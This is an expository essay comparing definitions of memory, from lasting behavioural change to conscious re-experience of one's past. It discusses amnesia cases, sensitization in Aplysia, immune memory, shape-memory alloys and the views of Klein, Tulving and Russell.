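# What counts as remembering: lasting change in behaviour or conscious recall, and what each definition says of non-conscious systems

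## Two meanings of remembering, and the terms needed to compare them

Memory is the capacity by which past experience affects what a person, an animal or perhaps some other system later does, thinks or feels. Psychologists, philosophers and biologists disagree about how much the word covers. Some apply it to any lasting change that experience leaves in behaviour. Others reserve it for the conscious recall of one's own past, which excludes much of what psychologists measure in memory laboratories. Whether a single cell or a computer program can remember anything depends partly on which definition is used. The same disagreement arises about human beings, and discussions of it usually begin with a short clinical report from 1911.

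### Claparède's pin

The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède had a patient with amnesia who kept her reasoning and her older memories but forgot each day's events. She never recognized him, though he greeted her regularly. Once, when they shook hands, he pricked her with a pin hidden in his palm. Afterwards she refused to shake hands with him, although she did not explicitly remember that he had done anything to her (Schacter, 1987, *Implicit Memory*).

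The story of the prick is one observation of one patient, and *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* calls it anecdotal, so it is weak evidence. Experiments also found the pattern. Schacter cites a 1912 report by Schneider, whose amnesic patients needed less and less of a fragmented picture to identify it over repeated trials, although they did not explicitly remember having seen it before. It is hard to say whether either case should be called remembering.

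"Memory" covers three things that usually occur together but did not in this woman. The first is an altered disposition, a lasting change in how someone tends to respond. She had this, since she used to take the doctor's hand and now would not. The second is a stored content, information that persists and that the person can draw on. It is hard to tell whether she had this, because her refusal may have drawn on information about what the doctor's hand had held, or it may have been an aversion that drew on no information. The third is an act of recalling, in which someone brings a past event back to mind. She could not do this at all.

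A patient described by the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff in 1889 provides a clearer example of stored content. Korsakoff had given the man electric shocks, which the man did not remember. When the man saw the case that held the apparatus, he said that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. He had met the machine only during his illness, so he must have learned its use in the sessions he could not recall. A flinch would have required only a changed disposition, not knowledge of what the machine did. Korsakoff concluded that his patients kept traces too weak to enter consciousness but strong enough to steer their ideas.

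The distinction also applies to people without brain damage. In a 1630 letter, René Descartes imagined a man who cries at a galliard, a lively dance tune, because something bad had happened to him whenever he heard one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* points out that this explanation fits both a man who cries without knowing why and a man who knows exactly which sad occasions the music brings back and could describe them. Some philosophers deny that the first man's case is genuine memory.

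Earlier writers often did not count a lasting effect without conscious recall as remembering, but they did not argue the point. Descartes wrote in 1649 that a childhood fright may stay imprinted on the brain for life with no memory of it remaining, and Leibniz, in 1704, allowed "remaining effects of former impressions without remembering them". The physiologist Ewald Hering objected in 1870 that people took memory to be "nothing more than our faculty of intentionally reproducing ideas". He extended the word to habits, and even to heredity and the development of the embryo. In contrast, the psychologist Endel Tulving complained in 1985 that researchers wrote whole books on memory without mentioning consciousness, although he held that "remembering is a conscious experience".

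### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Most psychologists describe memory as a three-stage process, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out as follows. Encoding is taking information in and putting it into a form that can last. Storage is keeping it over time and includes consolidation, the strengthening that makes a new memory more stable. Retrieval is getting it back. Suppose a new colleague introduces herself on Friday. Hearing her name and connecting it with her face is encoding, keeping it in memory over the weekend is storage, and greeting her by name on Monday is retrieval. The stages affect one another. For example, people who attend to a thing's meaning while encoding it typically remember it better than those who attend only to its look or sound.

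A failure to recall something does not show which step of this process broke down. The colleague's name may have faded, or it may still be there and come back when someone mentions its first letter. The same problem is harder in amnesia. *Revisiting the Continuum Hypothesis*, a review of Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe amnesia that results from lack of thiamine), reports that patients have deficits in both encoding and retrieving events. So when a patient cannot recall an event, she may not have encoded it, or she may be unable to retrieve it.

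"Retrieval" is also ambiguous. It can mean consciously calling something to mind, or any process by which stored information comes to guide what a system does, whether or not the system is aware of it. Much of the dispute over unconscious memory depends on which meaning a writer intends.

Some physical change must preserve the effect of an experience between encoding and retrieval. Researchers call this change the memory trace, or engram, a word Richard Semon coined. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the trace lies in groups of connected neurons, and neuroscientists can now identify such groups and reactivate them artificially.

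Philosophers have a separate reason for wanting a trace. Suppose a man got lost in a shopping mall at the age of four, forgot it completely, and heard the story from his parents years later. He now has a true belief about the event, but he does not remember it, because the belief comes from what his parents said. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that remembering requires a continuous causal line from the experience, through intervening states, to the present recollection. Most modern philosophers have added that the trace represents the past event or carries information about it. This is a further claim, since one could accept that the pin left a physical change in Claparède's patient and still doubt that the change was about a pin.

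### The standard division of human memory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes an approximate consensus on how to classify human long-term memory. The psychologist Larry Squire worked out this classification in most detail. It separates declarative memory, whose content the subject can in principle bring to mind, from non-declarative memory, in which past experience affects performance without needing recall.

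Declarative memory has two branches, episodic and semantic. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, such as a conversation over breakfast. Semantic memory is memory of facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, without re-experiencing how one learned them. Subject matter alone does not separate the two, because semantic memories can also be about one's own past. For example, a woman may know that she visited the CN Tower as a child only because her parents told her. Finding a better test for episodic memory is one of the main problems in the philosophy of memory.

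Non-declarative memory is more varied. Procedural memory is the retention of skills, such as riding a bicycle. Priming is a change in the response to one thing caused by earlier exposure to something related. For example, a person recognises the word "Toronto" faster after reading "CN Tower" than after reading "Colosseum". Conditioning is the learning of an association, as with the man who weeps at the galliard without knowing why. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* classifies the pin case as conditioning. These kinds of memory are grouped together because they are not declarative, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia they may have little else in common.

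People often use explicit and implicit memory interchangeably with declarative and non-declarative memory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does. Schacter, who introduced the terms explicit and implicit memory with Peter Graf in 1985, used them more narrowly. Explicit memory appears when a task requires conscious recollection of an earlier experience, and implicit memory when the experience improves performance on a task that does not require such recollection. A psychologist can show people a list of words and then test explicit memory by asking them to recall the list, or implicit memory by asking them to complete fragments of words, some of them from the list. The labels describe the person's experience during retrieval, and Schacter said they do not imply two separate systems in the brain.

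Memory tests reflect both meanings of remembering. Moscovitch, Goshen-Gottstein and Vriezen write in *Memory without Conscious Recollection* that some tests depend on conscious recollection, while others assess memory "merely by noting if behavior is altered by experience". Claparède's patient failed the first kind of test and passed the second.

### Consciousness and natural kinds

Autonoetic awareness is Tulving's term for the feeling, while recalling an event, that it happened to oneself in the past. It separates thinking back to a wedding from merely knowing its date. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, describe people as mentally travelling back in time to re-experience what happened. Tulving adopted the word late, but Hoerl and McCormack (2024), in *The history of episodic memory*, argue that the idea was in his work from the start. His first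 account of episodic memory, in 1972, already tied a remembered episode to the rememberer's knowledge of his own identity. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, questions whether episodic memory needs this awareness.

Phenomenal consciousness is a much wider notion. A system has it if there is something it is like for the system to be in a given state, such as being in pain or tasting coffee. This differs from information merely being available for use, since information can evidently guide a person's answer when they report no experience of it. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but may correctly identify a cross on a screen when asked to guess. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) describes the sight of the cross as available to the person but not consciously accessible.

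The two notions of consciousness are easy to confuse in the pin case. Claparède's patient was phenomenally conscious throughout. She presumably felt the prick and, when he next held out his hand, some unwillingness to take it, but she lacked autonoetic awareness of the prick. Her case, and the many experiments on amnesic patients since, can therefore show memory without awareness of remembering in a being who is otherwise conscious. Her case does not show whether a system with no experience of any sort can have memory.

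A natural kind is a category whose members share enough that findings about some can be extended to others. Gold is one, since what a chemist learns from one pure sample holds for the rest. If memory is a natural kind, research on a simple animal may tell us about human recollection. If it isn't, the two may share only a name. Kourken Michaelian has argued that memory as a whole is not a natural kind, because only declarative memory involves encoding, storing and retrieving content. Stanley Klein also separates episodic from semantic memory, because only episodic memory has its particular feel.

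### Four views of what memory is

With these terms in place, the competing definitions are short.

- On the broad view, memory is any lasting, experience-caused change in how a system responds.
- On the intermediate view, memory requires a system to encode some content, store it and later retrieve it, consciously or not.
- On the narrow view, memory requires conscious re-experience of one's own past.
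- On the pluralist view, there are several legitimate definitions of memory, and the needs of an inquiry settle which one to use.

Claparède's patient remembered the pin according to the broad view but not the narrow one. On the intermediate view, the answer depends on whether her refusal drew on information about pins or was only a conditioned aversion. A pluralist would first want to know why someone was asking, because a doctor testing whether she could still learn and a lawyer hoping to call her as a witness need different answers.

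The three views also lead to different conclusions about non-human cases. If a single cell contracts when touched, and contracts less after many harmless touches, it has a lasting change due to experience, so on the broad view it remembers. On the intermediate view, one would have to find some content that it stored. On the narrow view, it remembers only if it consciously re-experiences the earlier touches, which nobody has shown. A bird that returns to the spot where it hid a seed last week has a better claim to stored content, but its behaviour alone does not show whether it relives the hiding. A program that writes a user's name to a file and reads it the next morning has encoded, stored and retrieved something in the plainest sense, but doing this does not require it to feel that yesterday happened to it.

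So two people can agree on every fact about the cell, the bird and the program and still disagree about which of them remembers. This disagreement matters because people infer different things from the word. Someone who uses "remember" as Tulving did in 1985 would take the statement that a program remembers its user to imply that the program is conscious, whereas a biologist who uses it in Hering's sense would mean only that the program's earlier dealings with the user changed what it does now.

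## The broad view: memory as a lasting change in how a system responds

The physiologists who first defended the broad view argued for it from conscious recall. Suppose a woman sees a face one day and recalls it the next morning. She was not conscious of it while she slept, but something must have lasted through the night for her to recall it. Hering made this point in his 1870 lecture, which appeared in English in *On Memory* (1902). He thought that what lasted was a disposition of the nervous substance, a physical readiness to go through the same process again when a cue arrives. So even in people, memory is mostly unconscious and only occasionally leads to conscious recall.

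Hering found the same readiness in skills. A practised pianist can get through a piece with her mind on something else, though as a beginner she had to look for each key. He also included muscle, because a muscle fibre responds more strongly the more often its nerve has stimulated it. His argument works better for the face than for the muscle, because it shows that recall depends on a lasting non-conscious state. Someone could accept this and still refuse to call such a state memory where no recall ever follows.

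In *The Diseases of Memory* (1881), the French psychologist Théodule Ribot divided memory into the retention of a state, its reproduction, and its localization in the past, which he called recollection. He held that the first two are indispensable and that recollection completes memory without constituting it. One of his cases was a violinist with epilepsy who often lost consciousness for a moment during a performance but kept playing in time with the orchestra. This is weaker evidence for memory without consciousness than Ribot supposed, since a man who does not respond during a seizure may still have some experience, but it does show that a learned skill can continue without the player's normal awareness.

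In *The Mneme* (1921), the German zoologist Richard Semon distinguished the excitation a stimulus causes while it acts, the after-effect that fades within seconds or minutes, and the permanent change that may remain once the organism is back at rest. He called only the permanent change an engram. To detect one, an experimenter has to wait until the organism has settled, then apply a weaker stimulus than the original or a different one. If this produces the old response, and would not have done so before the original stimulus, the organism has kept an engram.

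Semon's example was a young dog that boys had pelted with stones. Before this, the sight of a boy bending down had no particular effect on the dog. Afterwards it ran away howling whenever it saw a boy bend down, a reaction that usually lasts for the rest of a dog's life. He also cited experiments by Davenport and Cannon on water fleas, which swim towards light. After a limited number of exposures, a quarter of the original light produced the same reaction or a stronger one.

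Semon avoided the word "memory" for all this because he thought he would have to use it much more widely than people normally did, which would cause endless misunderstanding. Later biologists were less cautious. In 1973 Eric Kandel, Pinsker and other colleagues reported long-term sensitization in the sea snail *Aplysia*. Sensitization is a stronger reaction to a mild stimulus after a harmful one. Herdegen, Conte and colleagues (2014), in *Immediate and Persistent Transcriptional Correlates of Long-Term Sensitization Training*, call long-term sensitization a form of long-term memory without further argument, which is now ordinary usage among neurobiologists.

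### Baluška and Levin's four conditions

The most careful recent version of the broad view comes from biology. *On Having No Head* (Baluška and Levin, 2016) defines memory as an "experience-dependent modification of internal structure" that is stimulus-specific and alters how the system will respond to future stimuli. Each of these four conditions excludes some kinds of change.

The change must depend on experience. A teenager's responses change at puberty, but mostly because of a developmental programme rather than anything that happened to her. "Experience" here means only that the system underwent something. Baluška and Levin describe their definition as "purely functional and minimalist" and set aside the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why any physical process should be accompanied by feeling. Reading "experience" as felt experience would make the definition much narrower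 than they intended.

The change must also be internal. Slime moulds, single-celled organisms that creep over surfaces, avoid places where slime already lies. The plant review *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* classes this as external memory, as opposed to somatic memory, which an organism keeps in its own body. It is doubtful whether the trail counts as memory on Baluška and Levin's wording, because the mould may respond to slime exactly as it always did, and only the ground has changed. But what counts as internal depends on what one takes the system to be. Baluška and Levin count traces that cells leave in the material between them, which is outside each cell but inside the body.

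Stimulus specificity is the hardest of the four to interpret. It could mean that different stimuli leave different changes, or that the altered response is confined to the stimulus that caused it. To study sensitization in the snail, experimenters shock its tail and then measure how long it withdraws its siphon, a small spout, after a light touch. Sensitization meets the weaker reading because the shock has a particular effect. On the stronger reading it is not memory, because the snail now reacts more to the touch, which did not cause the change.

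Finally, the change must alter later responses. This requires a medium that is "labile yet stable", meaning that experience can alter it but it then holds its new form for a while. Baluška and Levin set no minimum time. They speak of short-term memory in bacteria that follow a chemical gradient, whereas Semon would have asked whether anything remained after the excitation had died away.

### Two looser definitions

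David Glanzman's laboratory in Los Angeles uses the word "memory" more freely. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, gave snails tail shocks on two consecutive days and touched the siphon a day after the last shocks. The trained snails withdrew it for 56.4 seconds on average and the untrained ones for 1.2 seconds. The paper treats this difference as long-term memory. Its definition requires training to have a lasting effect on the reflex, but the effect need not be specific to the trained stimulus. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, state that the learning is non-associative, meaning that the animal need not connect one event with another. The journal's own summary of the snail experiment uses the slightly more guarded term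 "memory-like" in its title, *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia* (Carney, 2018).

Zlotnik and Vansintjan (2019), in *Memory: An Extended Definition*, define memory as "the capacity to store and retrieve information". This is the wording of the intermediate view, but they apply it so widely that it amounts to the broad view. They argue from two examples. In the first, a woman who has been worrying for a year about selling her house suddenly becomes anxious while driving to work. She then notices a billboard for an estate agent and realises she had seen it out of the corner of her eye. In the second, someone prods a sea snail hard and later prods it gently, and it withdraws as strongly as before. Its nerve cells stay sensitive for up to 24 hours.

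They reason that most people would grant that the driver's brain remembered something she wasn't thinking about, so memory does not require conscious attention. Without that requirement, they see no important difference between her and the snail.

The conclusion does not follow this easily. Someone who holds the narrow view will reject the first step and say that the driver remembered nothing until she thought about the house. Someone who accepts that step can still point to a large difference between the driver and the snail. The billboard upset her because of what it was about, and she could have explained the connection a moment later. The snail withdraws more strongly from a prod, but the example gives no evidence that it has kept any information about what happened beyond its increased sensitivity. If that sensitivity counts as stored information, then "information" means little more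 than a change that depends on the past.

### The condition written out

Suppose a system's response r depends on the stimulus x it receives and its internal state s, so that r = f(x, s). Let s₁ be its state some time after an experience e has ended, and s₀ the state it would have been in at that time without e. On the broad view, the system remembers e if f(x, s₁) differs from f(x, s₀) for some stimulus x. If responses vary by chance, the difference is between the probabilities of a response. Experimenters need untrained controls because the comparison is with what the system would have done without the experience. Comparing an animal with itself a week earlier would also pick up the effects of growth and ageing.

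Here is an invented example. An untrained cell contracts with probability 0.8 when something touches it. After many harmless touches the probability is 0.2. A biologist is handed a cell and knows only that it is as likely to have been trained as not. Before she tests it, her uncertainty about its past is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. She touches it once. If it contracts, there is an 80 per cent chance that it is untrained, and if it doesn't, there is an 80 per cent chance that it is trained. Either way her remaining uncertainty is

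−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so the single response has given her about 0.28 bits of information about the cell's past.

The figure depends on training and no training being equally likely. If only one cell in ten had been trained, the same touch would give an observer about 0.10 bits. The figure measures what an observer can learn from the cell, but does not show whether the cell uses any information.

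### Injury and fatigue

Suppose the biologist's cells have been poisoned instead of trained, and the poison also lowers the probability of contraction from 0.8 to 0.2. The arithmetic is the same, so one touch gives her 0.28 bits of information about whether a cell has been poisoned. Under the bare condition, a damaged or merely exhausted cell counts as remembering.

One way to tell these apart is to test whether the change is specific to the stimulus. The biologist can apply a different stimulus, such as a chemical that also makes untrained cells contract. If the trained cell contracts normally, its contracting machinery is neither worn out nor broken. Its touch sensor could still be damaged, though, because that would also leave the cell responding to the chemical but not to touch.

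An exhausted cell should recover after a pause, so a change that is still there the next day needs another explanation. Semon's waiting period was meant to rule out fatigue in this way. But recovery after rest doesn't prove that the cell was fatigued, since a learned reduction in response may also fade with rest. A more telling test is to give the cell one strong stimulus of another kind and then touch it again. If the contraction returns at once, neither injury nor exhaustion caused the reduction, because a strong stimulus would not repair a damaged sensor or give a tired cell rest.

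Sensitization needs different checks because the response gets stronger, which fatigue can't explain but injury might, just as sunburn makes skin more sensitive. The snails are shocked on the tail and tested with a touch to the siphon, so soreness at the site of the shock doesn't explain the stronger response. RNA from trained snails also lengthened the reflex in snails that had never been shocked.

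### A trace with no effect on behaviour

The tests so far measure a changed response, but a change can persist inside an animal after its behaviour has returned to normal. Bédécarrats and colleagues describe earlier work from their laboratory in which the memory for sensitization included an early component, which they call priming. Priming can persist without either the behavioural change or the associated changes at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. After one treatment disrupted the memory, priming allowed the experimenters to restore it. After a different treatment impaired the memory's consolidation, partial training was enough to induce the memory.

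The review *Preparing for Life After Birth* takes persistent new or changed behaviour, including measurable bodily responses, as the evidence that memories continue to exist. By that standard, the snail's reflex gave no evidence of memory during the interval when it was normal. The terminology database Loterre reproduces a definition by Josselyn and colleagues, in which an engram is the neural basis of stored information that gives an organism the ability to express memory in behaviour. An organism can have an ability without using it, so by their definition the snail may have had an engram throughout the interval.

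In the notation above, f(x, s₁) and f(x, s₀) are the same for the ordinary test touch, but s₁ and s₀ differ in how further training affects them. A defender of the behavioural definition can therefore keep it by counting any possible test, including a touch after more training, and not only the test that someone happened to run. But no experimenter can run every possible test, so a negative result never proves that a system has forgotten. And once possible behaviour counts, the claim that an animal remembers is a claim about its internal state, for which behaviour is the evidence.

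### The case for the broad view

The main advantage of the broad view is that researchers can test a system for memory without first establishing whether it is conscious. They give it an experience, wait, then measure its response and compare it with that of a control group. This works for a snail, a newborn baby or a patient who cannot say what happened to her, and researchers who disagree about whether snails are conscious can agree on the result.

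The broad view also counts conditioning and skill as memory. Psychologists already classify both as non-declarative memory, so a theory of memory that left them out would be odd.

The broad view has also been fruitful. Because researchers were willing to call the altered reflex of *Aplysia* a memory, they could look for the physical basis of memory in an animal with about 20,000 neurons, simple enough to study cell by cell. Herdegen and colleagues, for example, report that long-term sensitization requires changes in both gene transcription and protein production. Researchers might have obtained such results without calling the altered reflex a memory, but doing so encouraged people to ask whether the same processes occur in mammals.

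The extra conditions in a stricter biological definition are hard to justify. Sinz's definition, translated from German in *Memory and Self* (2013), requires learned information to be incorporated into neuronal structures and available for recall at arbitrary times. This excludes plants and single cells. But Baluška and Levin argue that neurons have no unique property that would justify counting only them. In their view, the important feature is that linked elements pass on signals and change their connections according to past activity, which also happens in other tissues.

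The broad view also does not have to exaggerate what simple organisms can do. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026), a review that discusses memory in plants, adds that speaking of plant memory does not attribute human-like consciousness to plants, which is correct on the broad view.

### Does everything remember?

The standard objection is that a definition this wide includes nearly everything. Schacter gives the example of a broken arm. The fracture is a lasting result of a fall, and it changes what a person does when someone throws her a ball, but nobody thinks her arm remembers the fall.

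Baluška and Levin can exclude the woman's fracture because it interferes with catching, writing and opening doors alike, so the change is not specific to any stimulus. If she now refuses to walk on ice because she slipped on it, that change is specific, and most people would call it memory. Zlotnik and Vansintjan have to rely on the word "retrieve" to exclude the fracture. A doctor can learn something about the fall from an X-ray, but nothing in the woman's body retrieves that information.

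The hearing loss that follows a very loud tone is an injury that is harder to exclude. It mainly affects pitches near that of the tone, often slightly above it. The change therefore comes from experience, lies inside the ear, is fairly specific to the stimulus, and alters how the person responds to sounds for years. It appears to meet all four conditions even though it is damage. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that the change come from a mechanism whose function is to adjust responses to experience. That seems a reasonable addition, but it would make the definition less simple, because testing a system's responses does not reveal a mechanism's function.

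Immune memory differs because the adjustment has a function. After a measles infection, the body keeps cells that recognise the measles virus and respond faster and more strongly when it returns. They don't do this for chickenpox. Immune memory meets all four conditions more clearly than the snail's reflex does. Zlotnik and Vansintjan accept it as memory, along with allergies, and supporters of the broad view have no good reason to hesitate. It seems absurd only if one assumes that the memory must belong to the person. One can say without contradiction that a woman who had measles as a baby doesn't remember it but that her immune system does, in the broad sense, because these are claims about different systems.

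Metals are harder to accept. Engineers set the shape of a shape-memory alloy, usually made of nickel and titanium, by holding it in a mould at around 500 °C. Once it has cooled, it can be bent, and moderate warming makes it spring back to that shape. A second heat treatment in a different mould gives it a different shape to return to. The treatment changes the metal's internal structure, the mould determines the shape it returns to, and the effect appears later, when the metal warms, so all four conditions seem to hold. The alloy even passes something like Semon's test, since much milder heat, without any mould, brings the shape back.

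Ribot faced an earlier form of this problem. If one lays a key on white paper in the sun and then puts the paper in a drawer, an image of the key can still be visible years later. Ribot granted that the paper retained an impression but said that its reproduction was passive and depended on an outside agency. Yet Semon's dog also needed an outside cue, the sight of a boy bending down. Ribot also replied that the foundations of memory lie in living matter. Semon likewise excluded inorganic bodies by holding that only a living organism can receive a stimulus. This excludes the alloy only by stipulating how the word is used, without identifying any difference in how the past affects the present. Semon did have a principled reason for excluding geysers and spring tides, which recur only when all their original conditions recur, whereas memory needs only a part of them. But the alloy also needs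 only a part, so this reason does not exclude it.

Zlotnik and Vansintjan answer the charge with what they call incorporation. Memory, they argue, requires a body, and one biological or chemical process must become part of another and change both permanently. On this account, files in the cloud are not memory by themselves, but they can play a part in it through devices that a person has learned to use. Requiring permanent change would exclude their own example of the snail, whose sensitivity lasts a day at most. Without that requirement, they would have to explain why a change in a metal's crystal structure is not incorporation too, and their demand for a living body repeats Ribot's stipulation.

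Baluška and Levin offer a better answer, though they give it for cognition in general. They place systems on a scale, and count a system as cognitive at some level to the extent that a model at that level helps to predict and control it. Applied to memory, this separates the immune system from the alloy reasonably well. A doctor who thinks of the immune system as remembering past infections will expect a vaccine to work and know roughly what a booster should do. For the alloy, temperature and crystal structure predict everything, and talk of remembering adds only a convenient label. But this makes the answer depend partly on which descriptions are useful to us, and a complete physical account of a snail might make talk of its memory seem as unnecessary as talk of the alloy's.

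In *Self-Improvising Memory*, Levin (2024) has since put more weight on how a system reinterprets its memories to suit its changed self and circumstances, preserving what matters in them but not every detail. Requiring reinterpretation would exclude a strip of metal, but it might also exclude much of what the broad view was designed to include, possibly the snail's longer reflex.

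## The narrow view: memory as conscious re-experience of one's past

The broad view has trouble with metals, but critics also object to what it implies about ordinary human thought. Klein (2014), in *What memory is*, starts from the definition most psychologists accept, that memory is whatever results from encoding, storage and retrieval. A woman who sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella is using what she has learned about clouds. Her weekend plans, her fear of dogs and her opinion of her boss also depend on past experience. Klein thinks nearly everything the brain does results from some kind of learning, apart from inborn responses and bodily regulation such as breathing. If depending on learning were enough to make a mental state a memory, the word "memory" would no longer separate remembering from planning, fearing or judging.

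### From the past and about the past

The woman's belief that dark clouds bring rain comes from her past, but it is about clouds. Klein thinks a memory must be about the past as well as come from it, and that mentioning a past event is not enough. For example, he knows when and where John Lennon was born, but he was not there, and knowing this does not feel like going back to the event.

He thinks the missing element is a feeling of living through an earlier experience again. An inference may trigger this feeling, but the person must have the feeling directly rather than infer it. Suppose a man finds a concert ticket in an old coat and concludes that he must have gone. He now has a belief about his past. If the ticket then brings the evening back, so that he seems to hear the band again, he has a memory.

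Klein also requires a causal link to an experience the person really had, so the feeling is not sufficient either. Someone who vividly "relives" a childhood accident that never happened has no memory of it, though he may be unable to tell. *Autonoesis and Belief in a Personal Past* (Klein, 2014) reviews the features philosophers have used to try to distinguish memories from imaginings. David Hume suggested that memories are livelier and that we are less free to alter them, but some imaginings are vivid and some memories faint. J. O. Urmson relied on the person's intention to recall, but many memories come to mind unintentionally. A feeling of pastness fits those memories better, but it does not prove that the event took place.

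Klein accuses other researchers of a fallacy, which runs as follows:

1. Memories are mental states that originate in past experience.
2. My present mental state originates in past experience.
3. Therefore, my present mental state is a memory.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. All oaks grow from seeds, and a dandelion grows from a seed, but a dandelion is not an oak. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise would have to be that all mental states originating in past experience are memories. A supporter of the broad view can adopt that premise as a definition, which makes her argument valid and shifts the disagreement to whether the definition is a good one. The complaint that the definition is too wide to be useful is therefore a stronger objection than the charge of bad logic.

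### What the narrow view excludes

Klein knows that his name is Stan. He must have learned it at some time, but he has no sense of returning to that time when he thinks of his name, so he counts this as knowledge and not memory. The same applies to recognising a Beatles song on the radio. A driver may simply know that her car is in lot 6, or she may relive parking it there, and Klein counts only the reliving as memory.

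His test is to replace "remember" with "know" and see whether the meaning changes. If someone who only heard the result says "I remember that Jan won the race", nothing important changes. If a spectator says it while picturing the finish, "know" leaves out the reliving. Skills fail the test more clearly, since a tennis player returning a serve is not reliving her lessons.

On this view there are no unconscious memories, and Klein calls the phrase "unconscious memory" an oxymoron. Hering gives the example of a sleeping woman who will recall a face in the morning. For Klein, while she sleeps she has only stored content, which might later contribute to a belief, a daydream or a memory. It becomes a memory when she re-experiences seeing the face. Klein agrees with Hering that something lasts through the night, but he doesn't call it a memory.

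He says almost nothing about machines. When he sets out the standard definition, he adds in brackets that he will not deal with the "memory" of artefacts such as computational devices. He does not argue that a computer cannot have memories, but his criterion implies that storing and retrieving records would not be enough.

Scrub jays act as though they recollect hiding their food, but Klein prefers the simpler explanation that stored information about time and place guides their search. He concludes that nobody can currently determine whether animals recollect.

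### Aristotle, Locke, Reid and James

Klein presents his view as a return to what philosophers thought for more than two thousand years. Aristotle held that memory is of the past, as perception is of the present and hope of the future. John Locke described memory as the mind's power to revive perceptions "with this additional perception annexed to them, that it has had them before". Thomas Reid thought that memory renews an earlier acquaintance with a thing, without help from reasoning or testimony. William James wrote in 1890 that a person must date a remembered event in his own past, not merely in the past, and that it must have a certain "warmth and intimacy".

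These writers all connect memory with one's own earlier experience, but it is less clear whether they all think remembering involves a feeling. Locke's "additional perception" might be a feeling or a judgement. Klein supports the first reading with a sentence taken from a 1996 article by David Owens, not from Locke's book. Reid emphasised belief, saying that a man must believe what he distinctly remembers. James's condition, "I must think that I directly experienced its occurrence", describes a thought.

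Aristotle is the hardest of them to count as a supporter of the narrow view. According to Falcon and Corcilius, the main aim of his short treatise on memory was to explain the role of memory in animal life. So either he believed that animals relive their past, which Klein thinks nobody can establish, or his concept of memory did not require reliving the past.

The tradition has exceptions, and the inclusive use of the word "memory" is also very old. Klein dates the idea of several kinds of memory to the French philosopher Maine de Biran in 1803, but he mentions in a note that Augustine had distinguished intellectual memory, sensory memory and memory of feelings fourteen centuries earlier.

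Even a unanimous tradition might be wrong about what belongs together in nature. Michaelian (2015), in *Opening the doors of memory*, gives the example of jade, which seems to be one substance but turned out to be two minerals. He thinks an inquiry into memory can start from intuitions but should not end with them. Klein had anticipated part of this objection. He concedes that people were wrong for centuries about the earth's place in the universe, but argues that they have better authority about their own experience. That is a good reason to believe that people relive past events, but it does not show that only this experience should count as memory, because introspection can reveal what an experience is like without settling how to classify it.

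### Russell's wide and narrow classes

Bertrand Russell, whom Klein also places in the tradition, used both a wide and a narrow notion in the same book. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he defined "mnemic phenomena" as responses of an organism that, as far as anyone has observed, we can explain only by counting events in its past among the causes. In such cases, past events A, B and C, together with a present stimulus X, cause a response Y. For example, a burnt child fears the fire even if the burn left no visible mark. The class includes habits, mental images, associations and knowledge of one's past.

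Russell took the word from Semon's work on the "mneme". Unlike Semon, he did not want to assume a trace before anyone had found one, so his definition mentions only the past event and the present response. He noticed that magnetised steel looks like ordinary steel but behaves differently because of its history. He thought such cases were less frequent and less important in non-living matter, and easier to explain by small changes of structure. He anticipated the difficulty about alloys but did not treat it as an objection.

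Russell distinguished "true memory" from habit. Being able to recite a poem is a habit, while recalling an occasion on which one read it is true memory. True memory requires a present image and a belief that what it shows happened in the past. A feeling of familiarity leads us to trust the image, and a feeling of pastness leads us to place it in time. Klein, in *Remembering With and Without Memory*, quotes Russell's view that memory-images differ from imagination-images only in the belief that accompanies them, which we might put into the words "this happened".

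This is close to the narrow view, but it differs slightly from the position Klein attributes to Russell, that memory is direct acquaintance with one's past. Klein's description fits Russell's views of about 1912 better than those of 1921, when he analysed memory as an image plus a belief. Russell also pointed out that the belief does not logically require that the event happened. The world could have begun five minutes ago, with people in it who "remembered" a past that never happened. By Klein's criteria, these people would have no memories from before that moment, however strongly they felt that they did.

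Russell did not have to decide which of his two classes was really memory, because he used them for different questions. The wide class was for the question of how an event long over can affect what an organism does now, and the narrow class was for the question of how we can know about such an event.

### How Tulving changed his definition

Klein's idea of a special awareness of the past comes from Tulving, whose definition of episodic memory changed considerably. In 1972 Tulving defined it as a system that receives and stores information about dated events and their relations in time and space, then transmits that information when required. Under this definition, a memory is episodic because of its content, namely what happened, where and when. Conscious awareness was included only as something the system supplied information to, and Tulving observes in *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic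 Memory* that the same was true of semantic memory.

By 1999 Tulving defined episodic memory by mental time travel and autonoetic awareness. He no longer mentioned encoding, storage and retrieval, because most memory systems have these stages. The change had begun in his 1983 book, where he proposed that recollection has a distinctive feel. Robert Crowder, a friend and persistent critic, realised that this feel had become "the controlling definition" of episodic memory, and argued that the evidence did not support it.

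Tulving traces the concept of autonoetic awareness to a patient known as K.C., who suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age 30. K.C. kept his intelligence, his language and most of his general knowledge. He could find his family's summer cottage on a map, say how long the drive took in weekend traffic, and report that he had spent a lot of time there, but he could not recall a single visit. Tulving described to him both invented events and the most striking real events of his life, such as a fight that broke his arm and the accidental death of his brother. K.C. said he remembered none of them, and the real events felt no more familiar than the invented ones. When he tried to think about his past or his future, he found "the same kind of blankness".

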